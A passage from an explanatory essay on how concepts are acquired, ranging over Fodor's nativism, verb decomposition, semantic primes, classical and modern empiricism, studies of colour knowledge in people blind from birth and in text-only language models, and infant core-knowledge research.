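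- CAUSE(John, GO(ball, UP)), meaning that John caused the ball to go up
- CAUSE(Mary, GO(block, UP)), meaning that Mary caused the block to go up

John, Mary, the ball and the block can't be part of what "lifted" means, because none of them is in both events. That leaves CAUSE, GO and UP as possible parts of its meaning. Siskind also assumes that every element in the meaning of a sentence comes from one of its words. So if the child has worked out from other sentences that "John", "the" and "ball" do not contribute CAUSE, GO or UP, "lifted" must contribute all three.

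The child still has to decide how CAUSE, GO and UP fit together. Six expressions are compatible with both events. The simplest is UP alone, and others leave out the causing or the direction. Only one contains all three elements, so the child concludes that LIFT(x, y) = CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), meaning that one thing lifts another when it causes the other to go up. Partial knowledge also helps with ambiguous scenes. Once the child knows that "lifted" involves CAUSE, they can rule out that "Mary lifted the block" means that Mary wants the block. A version that Siskind (1993) described earlier, in *Lexical Acquisition as Constraint Satisfaction*, could learn as many as 10,000 words from 20,000 simulated utterances.

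The procedure shows that a learner can find complex meanings by comparing situations, if it already has CAUSE, GO and UP. This is not evidence that LIFT is complex, because, as Siskind notes, the procedure works equally well if each word expresses a single unstructured symbol. There is also a counterexample to the formula, much like Fodor's for "paint". Someone who throws a ball into the air causes it to go up, but does not lift it.

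### A proposed universal list

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have looked for the basic elements, which they call semantic primes, by comparing languages. A prime is a meaning that nobody can paraphrase in simpler words without circularity, and that every language can express with a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase. Wierzbicka proposed 14 primes in 1972, and the list later grew to 65, including I, YOU, SOMETHING, GOOD, WANT, THINK, DO, HAPPEN, BECAUSE, NOT and IF.

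They offer two kinds of evidence. First, they have paraphrased many words, including hard-to-translate emotion words, using only the primes and a few intermediate terms. Second, they and other specialists have searched for each prime in unrelated languages, including Mandarin, Malay, Lao and Mbula, a language of Papua New Guinea. When a language seems to have one word for two primes, they usually argue that the word has two meanings. This is sometimes plausible, but it makes the claim that the primes are universal harder to refute.

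The list overlaps only partly with the elements in the formula for LIFT. It has BECAUSE, MOVE and ABOVE where the formula has CAUSE, GO and UP, and it treats DIE as basic. Comparing languages may not show which set is right, because minds with different primitives can express the same things, as the creatures with RED and BLUE did.

### Pinker against Cain

Pinker calls Fodor's view "extreme nativism" and thinks that Fodor gave up on defining "paint" too soon. He accepts all the counterexamples, but observes that each repair to the definition added concepts such as agent, intended effect and means to an end, which he had already identified from grammatical evidence. Fodor thought the definition was getting hopelessly complicated, but Pinker sees in it the same few elements that recur in many other verbs.

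Cain defends Fodor by pointing out that this evidence covers only part of what a verb means. The grammar groups "pour" with "dribble" because both involve letting gravity work, but it does not distinguish pouring from dribbling. Pinker himself says that "to butter" must contain a representation of a butterlike substance, and that this has no effect on the grammar. Cain argues that to refute Fodor, Pinker would also have to analyse what is distinctive about each verb, and he does not attempt to.

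A concept with parts is not primitive, even if one of those parts resists analysis. So if POUR contains an element for letting things fall, Fodor is wrong that POUR is primitive. But each verb would still need its own distinctive element, and if that element is primitive, nobody can learn it by combining others. A mind would then need about one innate item per verb, as Fodor supposed. Partial analyses reduce the innate stock only if the distinctive elements are also built from a small number of shared ones.

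Cain's other objection to the scope of the evidence is that it all comes from verbs, yet Pinker thinks that if "hit", "cut" and "break" are not innate, nouns like "trombone" and "carburetor" are even less likely to be. Grammar does provide some evidence about nouns. Levin and Rappaport Hovav note that English speakers count bottles but not, in the ordinary sense, vinegars, which suggests that these words represent objects and substances differently. But this distinction is too coarse to tell a trombone from a carburetor.

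Cain also argues that having parts does not make a concept learned, since a mind could have innate complex concepts. He then argues that the complexity of Pinker's analyses supports nativism. A child who hears "he poured milk into his tea" has to work out whether only liquids can be poured, whether the flow must be unbroken and whether pouring has to be deliberate. The answers differ even between closely related verbs. One can pour flour, for example, but not dribble it. Children settle on much the same meanings after hearing a verb a few times, and Cain thinks they could not do this unless they already had concepts like POUR.

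Cain identifies a weakness in this last argument when he replies to Pinker. Pinker objects that a child with a huge innate stock of concepts would not know whether a new word for a rabbit means RABBIT, HOPPING RABBIT or UNDETACHED RABBIT PART. Cain answers that a child who can build these concepts out of simpler ones faces the same choice, and that innate assumptions, such as that words usually name whole objects, could guide the child on either view. But similar assumptions could also guide a child who is building POUR. The speed of word learning is a reason to think that children are strongly biased towards some meanings, but it does not show whether the concepts they end up with have parts.

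Pinker and Cain's other disagreements are less decisive. Pinker repeats Putnam's objection that evolution could not have given us a concept of trombones before trombones existed, and Cain replies that useless traits can evolve alongside useful ones. That would explain how a useless concept could be innate, but not why it would match an instrument nobody had yet invented. Pinker also argues that if KILL and MELT both contain CAUSE, an account of how people use CAUSE would help explain how they use the other two. Cain responds that concepts with no common parts could still rely on a common mental process.

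### Parts without definitions

Fodor and his colleagues pointed out in 1980 that whatever is blue is coloured, although there seems to be no independent feature that one could add to COLOURED to define BLUE. They took this to show that such inferences do not depend on definitions, and proposed that the mind instead has a rule for inferring COLOURED from BLUE. It could have another rule for inferring MAN from BACHELOR.

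Pitt instead concludes that BLUE may contain COLOURED together with something that distinguishes blue from other colours, even if that something is not a concept anyone could use by itself. BLUE would then have a part but no definition. The philosopher Jerrold Katz had proposed an analysis of this kind. Gergely and Bever reach a similar position on "kill" and other causative verbs. They propose that the verb's meaning contains an element for causation, that this element does not define the verb, and that people also associate the verb with a stereotype that guides how they apply it in particular contexts.

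Pitt argues for parts on the grounds that they leave fewer facts unexplained. If FATHER consists of MALE and PARENT, that explains why "male father" is redundant and why every father is male. Someone who thinks FATHER has no parts needs a separate rule for each such fact. The argument is strong for FATHER, where the proposed parts give the whole meaning, but weaker for DOG, where ANIMAL is the only obvious candidate. Putnam also raised the possibility that cats might turn out to be robots, which makes it uncertain whether even ANIMAL is part of CAT or only something people firmly believe about cats.

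The evidence therefore supports Fodor's claim that few lexical concepts have full definitions, but not his stronger claim that they have no parts. The evidence for parts is clearest for verbs, where the same elements predict how people use new words. We have much less evidence about CARBURETOR, or about what makes dribbling different from pouring. Much of that difference lies in how the liquid looks as it falls, and butter differs from jam mainly in how it looks, feels and tastes. If these distinctive elements have parts of their own, many of those parts probably come from the senses.

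## Can concepts be built from what the senses supply?

The classical empiricists held that all the materials of thought come from experience. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), named two sources, sensation and reflection. Sensation informs us about things outside us, and reflection is our awareness of what our own minds are doing. These supply simple ideas, such as yellow, hard or sweet. The mind can neither invent a simple idea nor break one down, but it can combine simple ideas, compare them, and attend to some while ignoring others. The idea of gold, for example, combines yellowness, weight and malleability.

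David Hume described the mechanism more exactly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A person who sees red or feels pain has an impression. Thinking about red or pain later uses an idea, which is a fainter copy of the impression. Hume held that every simple idea copies an impression. Complex ideas need not copy anything, so someone who has seen gold and mountains can think of a golden mountain without having seen one. His first argument was that whenever we break an idea down, we end up with copies of impressions. His second was that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so that a blind man can have no notion of colours. Researchers have since been able to test this second claim.

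Hume also used the principle against ideas he distrusted. If nobody could find the impression that a philosophical term derived from, he concluded that the term meant nothing. Few modern empiricists go that far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they mostly make claims about how concepts depend on perception and movement, not about what concepts can mean.

This kind of empiricism needs unlearned primitives too. Hume wrote in 1748 that if "innate" means original, not copied from anything earlier, then all our impressions are innate and our ideas are not. Someone who sees a ripe tomato for the first time has an impression of red because of how human eyes and brains work, not because they used the tomato as evidence for a hypothesis about redness.

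The empiricist's stock of primitives is not obviously small either. Hume counted each distinguishable shade as a separate simple idea, and by common estimates people can tell apart a million or more colours. That is far more than the 60,000 or so lexical concepts that Laurence and Margolis attribute to an ordinary adult.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume noticed a counterexample to his own principle. He imagined a man who has seen colours for thirty years but has never seen one particular shade of blue. All the other blues are laid out in front of the man, from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice a gap where the missing shade belongs and could supply the shade from his own imagination. He would then have a simple idea without having had the corresponding impression. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify changing his principle.

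Hume's missing shade of blue isn't an unusual case, because one could say the same of a musical note or a degree of warmth. The man succeeds because colours vary along a few dimensions, usually hue, saturation and brightness. If he could distinguish 100 steps on each, three dimensions would give him 100³ = 1,000,000 colours, and he could work out the missing one from its neighbours. This account needs three primitives where Hume needed a million. But it gives up the claim that shades are simple, and the dimensions are part of the man's capacity to see colour, not copies of impressions.

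### Berkeley's triangle

Empiricists also have to explain general ideas. Locke thought people form the general idea of a triangle by leaving out whatever distinguishes one triangle from another. The resulting idea would be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied in 1710 that he could form no such idea. He could imagine a man with two heads, but any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized.

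Berkeley held that an idea of a particular triangle becomes general when we use it to stand for all triangles. Someone who proves a theorem while looking at a right-angled triangle has proved it for every triangle, provided the proof never relies on the right angle. Hume adopted this account. However, the same image could equally stand for right-angled triangles only, or for shapes in general, so the image alone does not determine what the person is thinking about, and something else has to select its relevant aspects.

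### Barsalou's simulations

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) that attention selects the parts of sensory experience from which concepts are built. When someone sees a bicycle, neurons in the visual areas of the brain respond to its edges, colours and movement. On his account, attention picks out a component, such as the shape of the wheels, and association areas store a record of the neural activity for that component. The brain adds records from other bicycles, along with records of the feel of pedalling and the sound of a bell. Barsalou calls the resulting body of information a simulator. When the person thinks about bicycles, the simulator partly reactivates the sensory and motor areas, which produces a simulation of a bicycle. The same simulator can produce different simulations on different occasions, such as a racing bicycle or a rusty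 one.

The records are patterns of neural activity and need not be conscious images, so Barsalou can answer Berkeley. A drawn line must have a particular length, but a neuron can respond to the slant of a line whatever its length. A stored record can therefore leave out details that a picture must include.

Unlike photographs, simulators can also be combined and used to make judgments. A person with simulators for lamps, tables and the relation of being above can simulate a lamp above a table. They can also match a bicycle simulator to something they see, and so judge, truly or falsely, that it is a bicycle.

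Barsalou's opponents think that concepts are amodal, meaning that they belong to no particular sense. Symbols in a language of thought are usually amodal too. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how perceptual states turn into such symbols. If the symbol DOG gets its connection to dogs from stored memories of how dogs look and sound, he argues, then the memories are enough to represent dogs without the symbol.

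Barsalou's own theory requires some unlearned basis for concepts. Attention can pick out the shape of a wheel only if the brain already processes shape separately from colour. The 1999 theory does not specify which features perception provides or why attention favours some of them. Barsalou (2015) acknowledges strong genetic constraints on which features a concept can represent.

### Prinz's proxytypes

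The philosopher Jesse Prinz developed a related view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). Someone who knows about dogs has a network of perceptual memories of them. When they think about a dog, working memory draws on part of this network, perhaps the look of a husky if the conversation is about sledges. Prinz calls this part a proxytype, because it acts as a proxy for dogs in the person's thinking.

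Prinz thinks a proxytype represents dogs because of its causal relation to dogs, rather than because it resembles them, as Hume's theory would have it. Prinz can therefore say, as Fodor does, that a concept applies to atypical members of a category. His theory also allows concepts of things with no characteristic look, as long as some perceptible sign of them reliably activates the concept.

Much of the evidence for both theories comes from experiments in which thinking about something engages perceptual or motor areas. Edouard Machery objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people who believe in amodal concepts also believe that people use mental images, since these help with some tasks. Both sides would therefore expect a person thinking about a hammer to visualise one. To refute the amodal view, an experiment would have to show that no amodal representation was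 involved, which is much harder.

### Mandler's infants and the barking dog

On Mandler's account, infants' earliest concepts contain very little of what the senses deliver. She distinguishes concepts from perceptual schemas, which let a baby recognise dogs as familiar and tell them from cats. When a baby attends to something, a process she calls Perceptual Meaning Analysis redescribes it in terms of paths, containers, surfaces, contact and links between things. At the Cognitive Science Society's 2005 symposium, she listed about 16 such spatial elements and guessed that 30 might be enough.

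Three of Mandler's elements give an infant a first concept of an animal as something that starts moving without contact, interacts with other things at a distance and moves rhythmically. An inanimate thing starts moving only on contact, does not interact at a distance and moves mechanically. On this view, a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL and only later acquires DOG. RED, which Hume would have counted among the simplest ideas, comes much later. Mandler says that children may be three before they make any progress with colours.

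She illustrated the difference between seeing and conceiving with an example. She was past fifty when, bored in a seminar, she noticed that people's eyes are level with their ears. She had seen countless faces, but in her concept of a face the ears were lower.

Fodor responded with the argument he had used about GREEN. A child who divides animals into those that bark and those that don't has to notice that one of them is barking. He said that nobody can do that without hearing it as barking, and that this takes the concept BARK.

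Mandler answered that babies need not describe the dog in this way. Their perceptual schemas already respond differently to dogs and cats, and they can link a different word to each schema. At the conceptual level, they then know only that some self-moving things go with the word "dog" and others with the word "cat". She granted that this is not much of a concept, and that the later stages might involve hypothesis testing.

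Mandler's reply shows that Fodor was too quick to infer that a baby who responds to barking has the concept BARK. A baby's hearing could register barks without the baby having a concept of them, just as English speakers' hearing registers "r" and "l" without their having concepts of those sounds. But Mandler does not explain how the baby then acquires BARK. Perceptual Meaning Analysis can only produce descriptions in its own vocabulary, which includes terms like path and container, and no combination of these describes the sound of a bark.

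### Making new features

Research on perceptual learning suggests how a mind might get beyond a fixed vocabulary of this kind. Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued in *The Development of Features in Object Concepts* (1998) that people create new perceptual features when they need them to sort things. In an experiment that Schyns published with Luc Rodet in 1997, people learned to classify pictures of invented "Martian cells". One kind contained a blob of a certain shape, a second contained a different blob, and a third contained both blobs joined together. People who learned the third kind last saw the joined blobs as two features, while people who learned it first treated them as one. When both groups then saw cells with the two blobs apart, they classified them differently.

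David Landy and Goldstone took this further in *How We Learn About Things We Don't Already Understand* (2005), which described two ways training can produce a new feature. Parts that regularly occur together can fuse into a unit that people detect as a whole. A single dimension can also split. For example, most people find it hard to judge a colour's saturation while ignoring its brightness, but they improve with practice. Landy and Goldstone concluded that learners do not have to build everything from a fixed set of features, because experience can tune the mind to new ones.

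Fusing two blobs into one feature does not increase expressive power, because anyone who had a concept for each blob and a concept of being joined could already think about the joined shape. Fusion could still give them a new primitive, since the fused feature need not have the old concepts as parts. Splitting saturation from brightness might increase expressive power, because a person who has never separated them may have no combination of concepts that expresses saturation.

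The eye must have registered saturation all along, as a defender of Fodor would say, but as with the baby and the barking, registering a property is not the same as having a concept of it. The experiments are weak in a different way, because they measure how well people sort and discriminate, and people might improve at both without gaining anything they could use in other thoughts. Perceptual learning is also limited by what the senses register, so it could not give the concept SWEET to the creature in the world of eight kinds of object.

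### NOT, CAUSE and JUSTICE

The concept NOT has no distinctive look, sound or feel. Barsalou proposes that people acquire it by comparing simulations with the world. For example, a listener hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulates this and looks outside. If the simulation fits the scene, the experience of a successful match can help to ground TRUE. If it does not, the experience of a failed match can help to ground FALSE and NOT. But people can also use NOT when they are not comparing anything, as when they suppose that if it does not rain tomorrow, they will go for a walk.

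Prinz considered basing OR on feelings of hesitation. This has a similar problem, since a waiter can tell a customer that the meal comes with soup or salad without hesitating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his more considered view is that logical concepts are operations the mind performs rather than representations. Thoughts would then have no logical form, which would make it hard to distinguish thoughts that are logically equivalent. For example, someone could believe that Ann and Bill are not both at home without having worked out that either Ann or Bill is out.

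Locke could have classed such operations under reflection, but the empiricist would still face a difficulty. As in the world of eight kinds of object, NOT cannot be built from AND and OR. If NOT comes from the mind's ability to compare or reject, then the unlearned basis includes an ability that is not sensory.

Hume himself worried about CAUSE. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first arrive and the second move off, but we do not see that the second had to move. Hume argued that after many such collisions, the sight of the first ball leads us by habit to expect the second to move, and that our idea of necessary connection copies the feeling of this transition in our minds. But people often judge that one thing caused another when they had not expected it, as when an unfamiliar food makes them ill.

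The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte found evidence in the 1940s that Hume had underestimated vision. Adults who watched one shape touch another on a screen reported seeing the first launch the second if the second moved immediately, but not if it moved after a noticeable delay. An empiricist can say that such experiences supply the missing impression, while a nativist can say that a visual system that turns patterns of movement into an impression of causing has something very like CAUSE built in. Evidence from newborns bears on which description is better. Either way, people also apply CAUSE where there is nothing to see, for example when they say that high interest rates cause unemployment.

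For abstract concepts such as JUSTICE, Barsalou appeals to whole situations and what people feel in them. Thinking about justice might involve simulating a judge who hears both sides, or the anger of someone who has been cheated. Experiments that ask people to list properties of concepts give this some support. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a finding that emotion concepts rely more on sensations from inside the body than other abstract concepts do.

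These scenes have the same problem as prototypes. A trial can be orderly and courteous and still be unjust, so resembling a typical scene of justice does not make something just. Prinz can reply that the scenes need only connect the thinker to justice in the right causal way. But just outcomes have no common effect on the senses, so it is hard to see what the connection would be. The most plausible connection is through other people's use of the word. Someone who relies on their use is learning from language, as blind people do when they learn about colour.

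### What people blind from birth know

Locke told a story about a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* quotes the passage, in which Locke concludes that nobody can get a simple idea from a definition. Early educational psychologists similarly dismissed blind people's use of visual words as empty talk.

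Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that this was wrong. They studied a blind four-year-old who held out her hands when they asked her to look. When they asked her to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She also knew that sighted people could see colours and that she could not.

Larger studies have since compared blind and sighted adults. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to each rate about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning. Both groups' ratings agreed about equally well with those of a separate sighted sample. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation with that sample was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group, where 1 means identical rankings of the pairs and 0 means unrelated rankings.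 For verbs such as "glow" and "sparkle", the correlations were 0.93 and 0.91.

The blind participants' answers varied no more than the sighted participants' did. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones and separated light verbs by how intense and how steady the light is, for example "blaze" from "glow" and "glow" from "twinkle".

Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is patchier. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, and the pig with the flamingo, but blind people did not. In a separate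 task, ordering animals by size, blind people agreed with a larger sighted sample about half the time, compared with 81 per cent for other sighted people.

The researchers expected that if blind people mainly remember what others tell them, colour would be the easiest property to learn. Sighted people used fewer words for the colours than for the shapes or textures, and agreed on them more. But the two groups differed most on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Blind people's colour groups partly followed how closely the animals were related, while sighted people's did not. It is sensible to infer that related animals look alike, but this works much better for shape and texture than for colour.

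Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a later experiment by Kim's team that asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people for the usual colours of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with almost all of the sighted ones. But the groups agreed about which things come in consistent colours. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour and that two books might not. They also made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power.

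Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested whether blind people can work out how many colours an object has from its purpose in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. Colours help half of these objects do their job, such as a book of fairy tales, but not the other half, such as an instruction manual. Both groups gave higher numbers to the first kind. Separate participants rated how useful it is for each object to have many colours, and their ratings predicted the blind group's answers (0.82) about as well as the sighted group's (0.84). One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

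Vision still affects how people learn. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared 40 blind children, two years old on average, with 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children's spoken vocabulary was about half a year behind. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind people in an earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

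Brain imaging also suggests that blind and sighted people share some conceptual organisation. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the brains of people born blind respond selectively to words for living things, and that the same area responds to words for light events in blind and sighted people.

### What a model can learn from text

Blind people have four other senses, so their success does not show how much language alone can supply. Language models trained only on text come closer to showing this. Hauptman and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the same 60 objects, and its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. When they compared the two objects in each pair, such as the fairy tale book and the manual, the model's answers correlated with the blind group's (0.6) but not reliably with the sighted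 group's (0.23). Blind people and the model could rely only on language in this task, though they probably used it in different ways. GPT-4 can also supply colours that few people would remember, such as pink for axolotls. Smaller models sometimes describe bananas as green, because people mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual.

How well language models match human judgments depends on the question. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) found that models could predict people's judgments about sensory stimuli, partly from associations between words. Models do worse on questions about how people experience things through their bodies. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models matched people well on how emotional or striking a word's meaning is, but poorly on its sensory and motor aspects. A 2025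 study cited in *The Grounding Gap* found the same pattern.

*The Grounding Gap* took two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. The models' lists differed greatly from people's in how much they drew on bodily and emotional experience. But when the researchers looked inside two of the models, they found features related to these kinds of experience, so these models have some of the information even when they do not use it as people do.

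Many recent models also learn from images, which makes them less useful for this question. For instance, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts were close to people's, but the version they tested had learned from pictures as well as text.

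### Facts about red and the concept RED

Most of these studies measure what Shea calls conceptions, in this case knowledge of facts, such as that red resembles orange or that stop signs are all the same colour. Bedny and colleagues considered whether blind participants had only learned which words tend to occur together. They thought this unlikely, partly because similarity ratings predict performance in other conceptual tasks, and partly because blind people define and use visual words sensibly. The results from text-only models weaken the first reason, since a system that has only processed words can produce similar ratings.

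A better reason to think that blind people have colour concepts is that someone blind from birth can wonder whether a scarf is red, regret that it is, or conclude that it will clash with a green coat. RED combines freely with their other concepts, as the generality constraint requires. They cannot sort things by colour unaided, but most of us have the concepts ELM and BEECH without being able to tell the trees apart. If having a notion of colour means being able to think about colours, then Hume was wrong that a blind man can have no notion of them.

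An empiricist can reply that the blind person has a different concept. Sighted people's RED would contain a copy of the impression of red, while a blind person's RED would be something like THE COLOUR THAT SIGHTED PEOPLE CALL "RED". *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions* describes colour as an abstract idea for blind people, which they can learn about only through communication. Alternatively, both groups may have the same concept, with the image of red being part of a sighted person's conception. Neither similarity ratings nor the knowledge that bananas are yellow can show which view is right.

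Whether a blind person's RED is a description matters for Fodor's argument, because a description is a complex concept, which they could have built from concepts they already had, such as COLOUR and PEOPLE. The studies give some reason to doubt that it is a description. Half of the blind participants in Kim's experiment did not say that bananas are yellow, but it would be strange to conclude that they lacked YELLOW, or that they would acquire a new concept by learning that bananas are yellow. So YELLOW does not seem to consist of facts about typical yellow things. A description that mentions only the word "yellow" avoids this objection, but a blind person who forgot the word could presumably still think about the colour.

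If no description captures the concept of yellow, people blind from birth have a primitive concept of it that they acquired from other people's talk, without any sensory copy. That would refute the classical empiricist account of yellow, one of its standard examples, but it would not explain how talk could give anyone a new primitive.

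## What do infants and animals represent before they could have learned it?

Nobody acquires the concept NOT by looking at things, and probably nobody acquires CAUSE that way either. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, thinks most words pose the same problem, because perceptual features cannot express what "good", "seven", "gold" or even "dog" means. Moderate nativists conclude that children start with some abstract concepts or specialised learning mechanisms as well as their senses, but not with concepts such as CARBURETOR. Someone who already thinks in terms of objects, causes and purposes is well placed to learn about carburettors, though moderate nativists still have to explain how that learning happens.

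Carey also separates two meanings of "primitive". A concept may be primitive for an adult because other adult concepts are built from it, or for a child because the child starts with it. If nobody can learn a new primitive, as Fodor argued, every adult primitive must be among those the child started with. If people can learn new primitives, an adult may have some that no infant has, and studying infants will show only which concepts people start with.

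### The acquisition base

Laurence and Margolis think that nativists and empiricists misdescribe their disagreement when they argue over whether anything is innate, because both sides believe in innate structure. Something has to explain why children learn about the world and rocks do not. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who said that even a behaviourist is "up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

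They ask instead what is in the acquisition base, their term for all the psychological structures that people do not acquire by learning or any other psychological process, and that ultimately explain how people acquire everything else. For an empiricist, the base consists mostly of sensory and motor representations plus a few general-purpose learning mechanisms. A rationalist (their other word for a nativist) adds abstract representations and mechanisms that work only in one domain. The two views differ in degree, and the same person could be a rationalist about faces and an empiricist about furniture.

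On this account, nativism is a theory of how people learn. A nativist about faces thinks a baby learns its grandmother's face with a mechanism that it does not use for learning about cups, not that it is born knowing what she looks like. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean only "unlearned", and warns against taking it to mean "unalterable". For example, people have an innate dislike of bitter tastes but can come to enjoy them. He also points out that empiricists already accept some specialised mechanisms, because vision and hearing are separate systems for learning about the world. The dispute is about how much specialisation there is beyond the senses.

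### Learning from too little

The best-known argument for a rich base, which philosophers call the poverty of the stimulus, is that learners end up with more than a general-purpose mechanism could have extracted from their experience. The clearest cases come from animals. The Austrian biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels without other squirrels and without any solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they dug and buried them like any other squirrel. They made the same movements on the hard floor of a room, patting it as if pressing down earth.

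Critics object that every learner goes beyond the evidence. Someone who has eaten a few curries can recognise a new one, and nobody thinks this requires an innate mechanism for curry. Margolis and Laurence reply that the argument compares two kinds of learner. A general-purpose learner would also know more than it had observed, so the nativist has to show that it would have gone wrong, or would not have known which features of the evidence mattered. This comparison makes the argument harder to attack, but also harder to establish, because it depends on knowing the limits of general-purpose learning.

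Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, apply the argument to concepts of what might have been and what must be. A learner who could represent only how things actually are might watch a cup wobble on the edge of a table and settle, but could not treat anything in the scene as evidence that the cup might have fallen. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis call this kind of argument the argument from initial representational access.

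This is close to Fodor's reasoning about GREEN. Because Laurence and Margolis reject his conclusion, they need an innate "glimmer" of possibility that lets the child make sense of the evidence but is less than the concepts the child later learns.

### Universality, brains, food and coloured walls

*The Building Blocks of Thought* contains seven arguments, which Laurence and Margolis treat as a single inference to the best explanation, so the case does not rest on any one of them. The argument from early development and the argument from animals have the most experiments behind them. The other five are the argument from initial representational access and four more.

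If people with very different upbringings all have a concept, that is some reason to think it comes from their shared nature. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested concepts of geometry by showing sets of six figures to the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with little schooling and few words for geometry, and asking which figure did not belong. The Mundurukú chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-sixth expected from guessing. But straight lines and corners are everywhere, so people could all have learned the same concepts from seeing them. Universality is better evidence that a concept is innate when the concept is of something nobody can see.

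Empiricists often cite the brain's ability to reorganise itself after injury or unusual experience. Laurence and Margolis answer that the limits of this ability favour nativism. Martha Farah and colleagues described Adam, a boy who suffered brain damage from meningitis when he was a day old. At sixteen he was still far worse at recognising faces than other things. If people learned to recognise faces with the same mechanism as everything else, healthy parts of his brain should have been able to take over.

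Animals learn some connections much more readily than others, which is called prepared learning. Rats that fall ill hours after drinking flavoured water later avoid the flavour, but not the sights and sounds that accompanied it. Rats that receive an electric shock do connect it with sights and sounds, but only if the shock follows within seconds. Some birds connect illness with colour, and vampire bats, which eat only blood, do not learn to avoid tastes at all. These differences are strong evidence against a single mechanism for all associations, though they concern associations more than concepts.

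Laurence and Margolis also argue from cognitive quirks, meaning odd patterns that a general learner would have no reason to produce. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room while 18-month-olds watched, turned the children round until they lost their bearings, and let them search. The children used the shape of the room, so they often went to the diagonally opposite corner, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They did this even when they could have used a brightly coloured wall to identify the right corner. Rats behave the same way. When adults searched a room with no landmarks, many said they were guessing, yet they went only to the corners that matched the room's shape.

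### Spelke's core knowledge

Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has the most detailed account of what infants start with. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) proposes at least six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each represents abstract properties, such as the solidity of an object that nobody has touched. On her account, the systems work automatically and unconsciously from birth through adulthood, and humans share them with other animals.

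In Spelke's first work on objects, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block to reveal either one rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had taken the rod to be continuous should have found the two pieces surprising and looked at them longer. They did so when the visible ends of the rod had moved together, but looked equally at both outcomes when the rod had been still. Infants also saw one rod when the experimenters moved them along with it, so their perception depended on the rod's motion through the room rather than across their field of view.

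In early experiments, newborns seemed unable to perceive a partly hidden rod as complete, which suggested that babies learn to do this within a few months. Then Eloisa Valenza and colleagues showed newborns a rod that jumped rapidly between positions instead of moving smoothly, and the newborns did perceive it as complete. The part of the brain that handles such motion works at birth, while the systems for smooth motion mature later. A newborn's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that the ability is learned.

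Spelke and others also report that young infants expect hidden objects to keep existing, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. The computer scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum suggest that the object system works like the physics engine of a video game, which uses the positions, sizes and movements of objects at one moment to compute them for the next. Run in reverse, the system could estimate properties the infant cannot see, such as weight, from how things move.

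Ten-month-old infants can represent an object as something that persists, but they do not yet use the difference in kind between a duck and a shoe to count them as two things. Fei Xu and Susan Carey let infants of this age see a toy duck come out from one side of a screen and go back, then a shoe do the same on the other side. The infants never saw both at once. When the screen came down, they were no more surprised to find one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In another experiment, objects appeared from behind two screens with a gap between them, and infants expected two objects because nothing could have crossed the gap unseen. If DUCK and SHOE are innate, as radical concept nativism implies, seeing plenty of ducks and shoes had not made those concepts available for counting things, so the results fit moderate nativism better.

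Infants also have expectations about agents. Three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer when the hand repeated its familiar path than when it reached straight for the object, apparently because the detour was no longer needed. They did not look longer if the object had lit up without the hand touching it. By ten months, infants who have seen a character work harder to reach one target than another expect it to choose that target when both are equally easy to reach.

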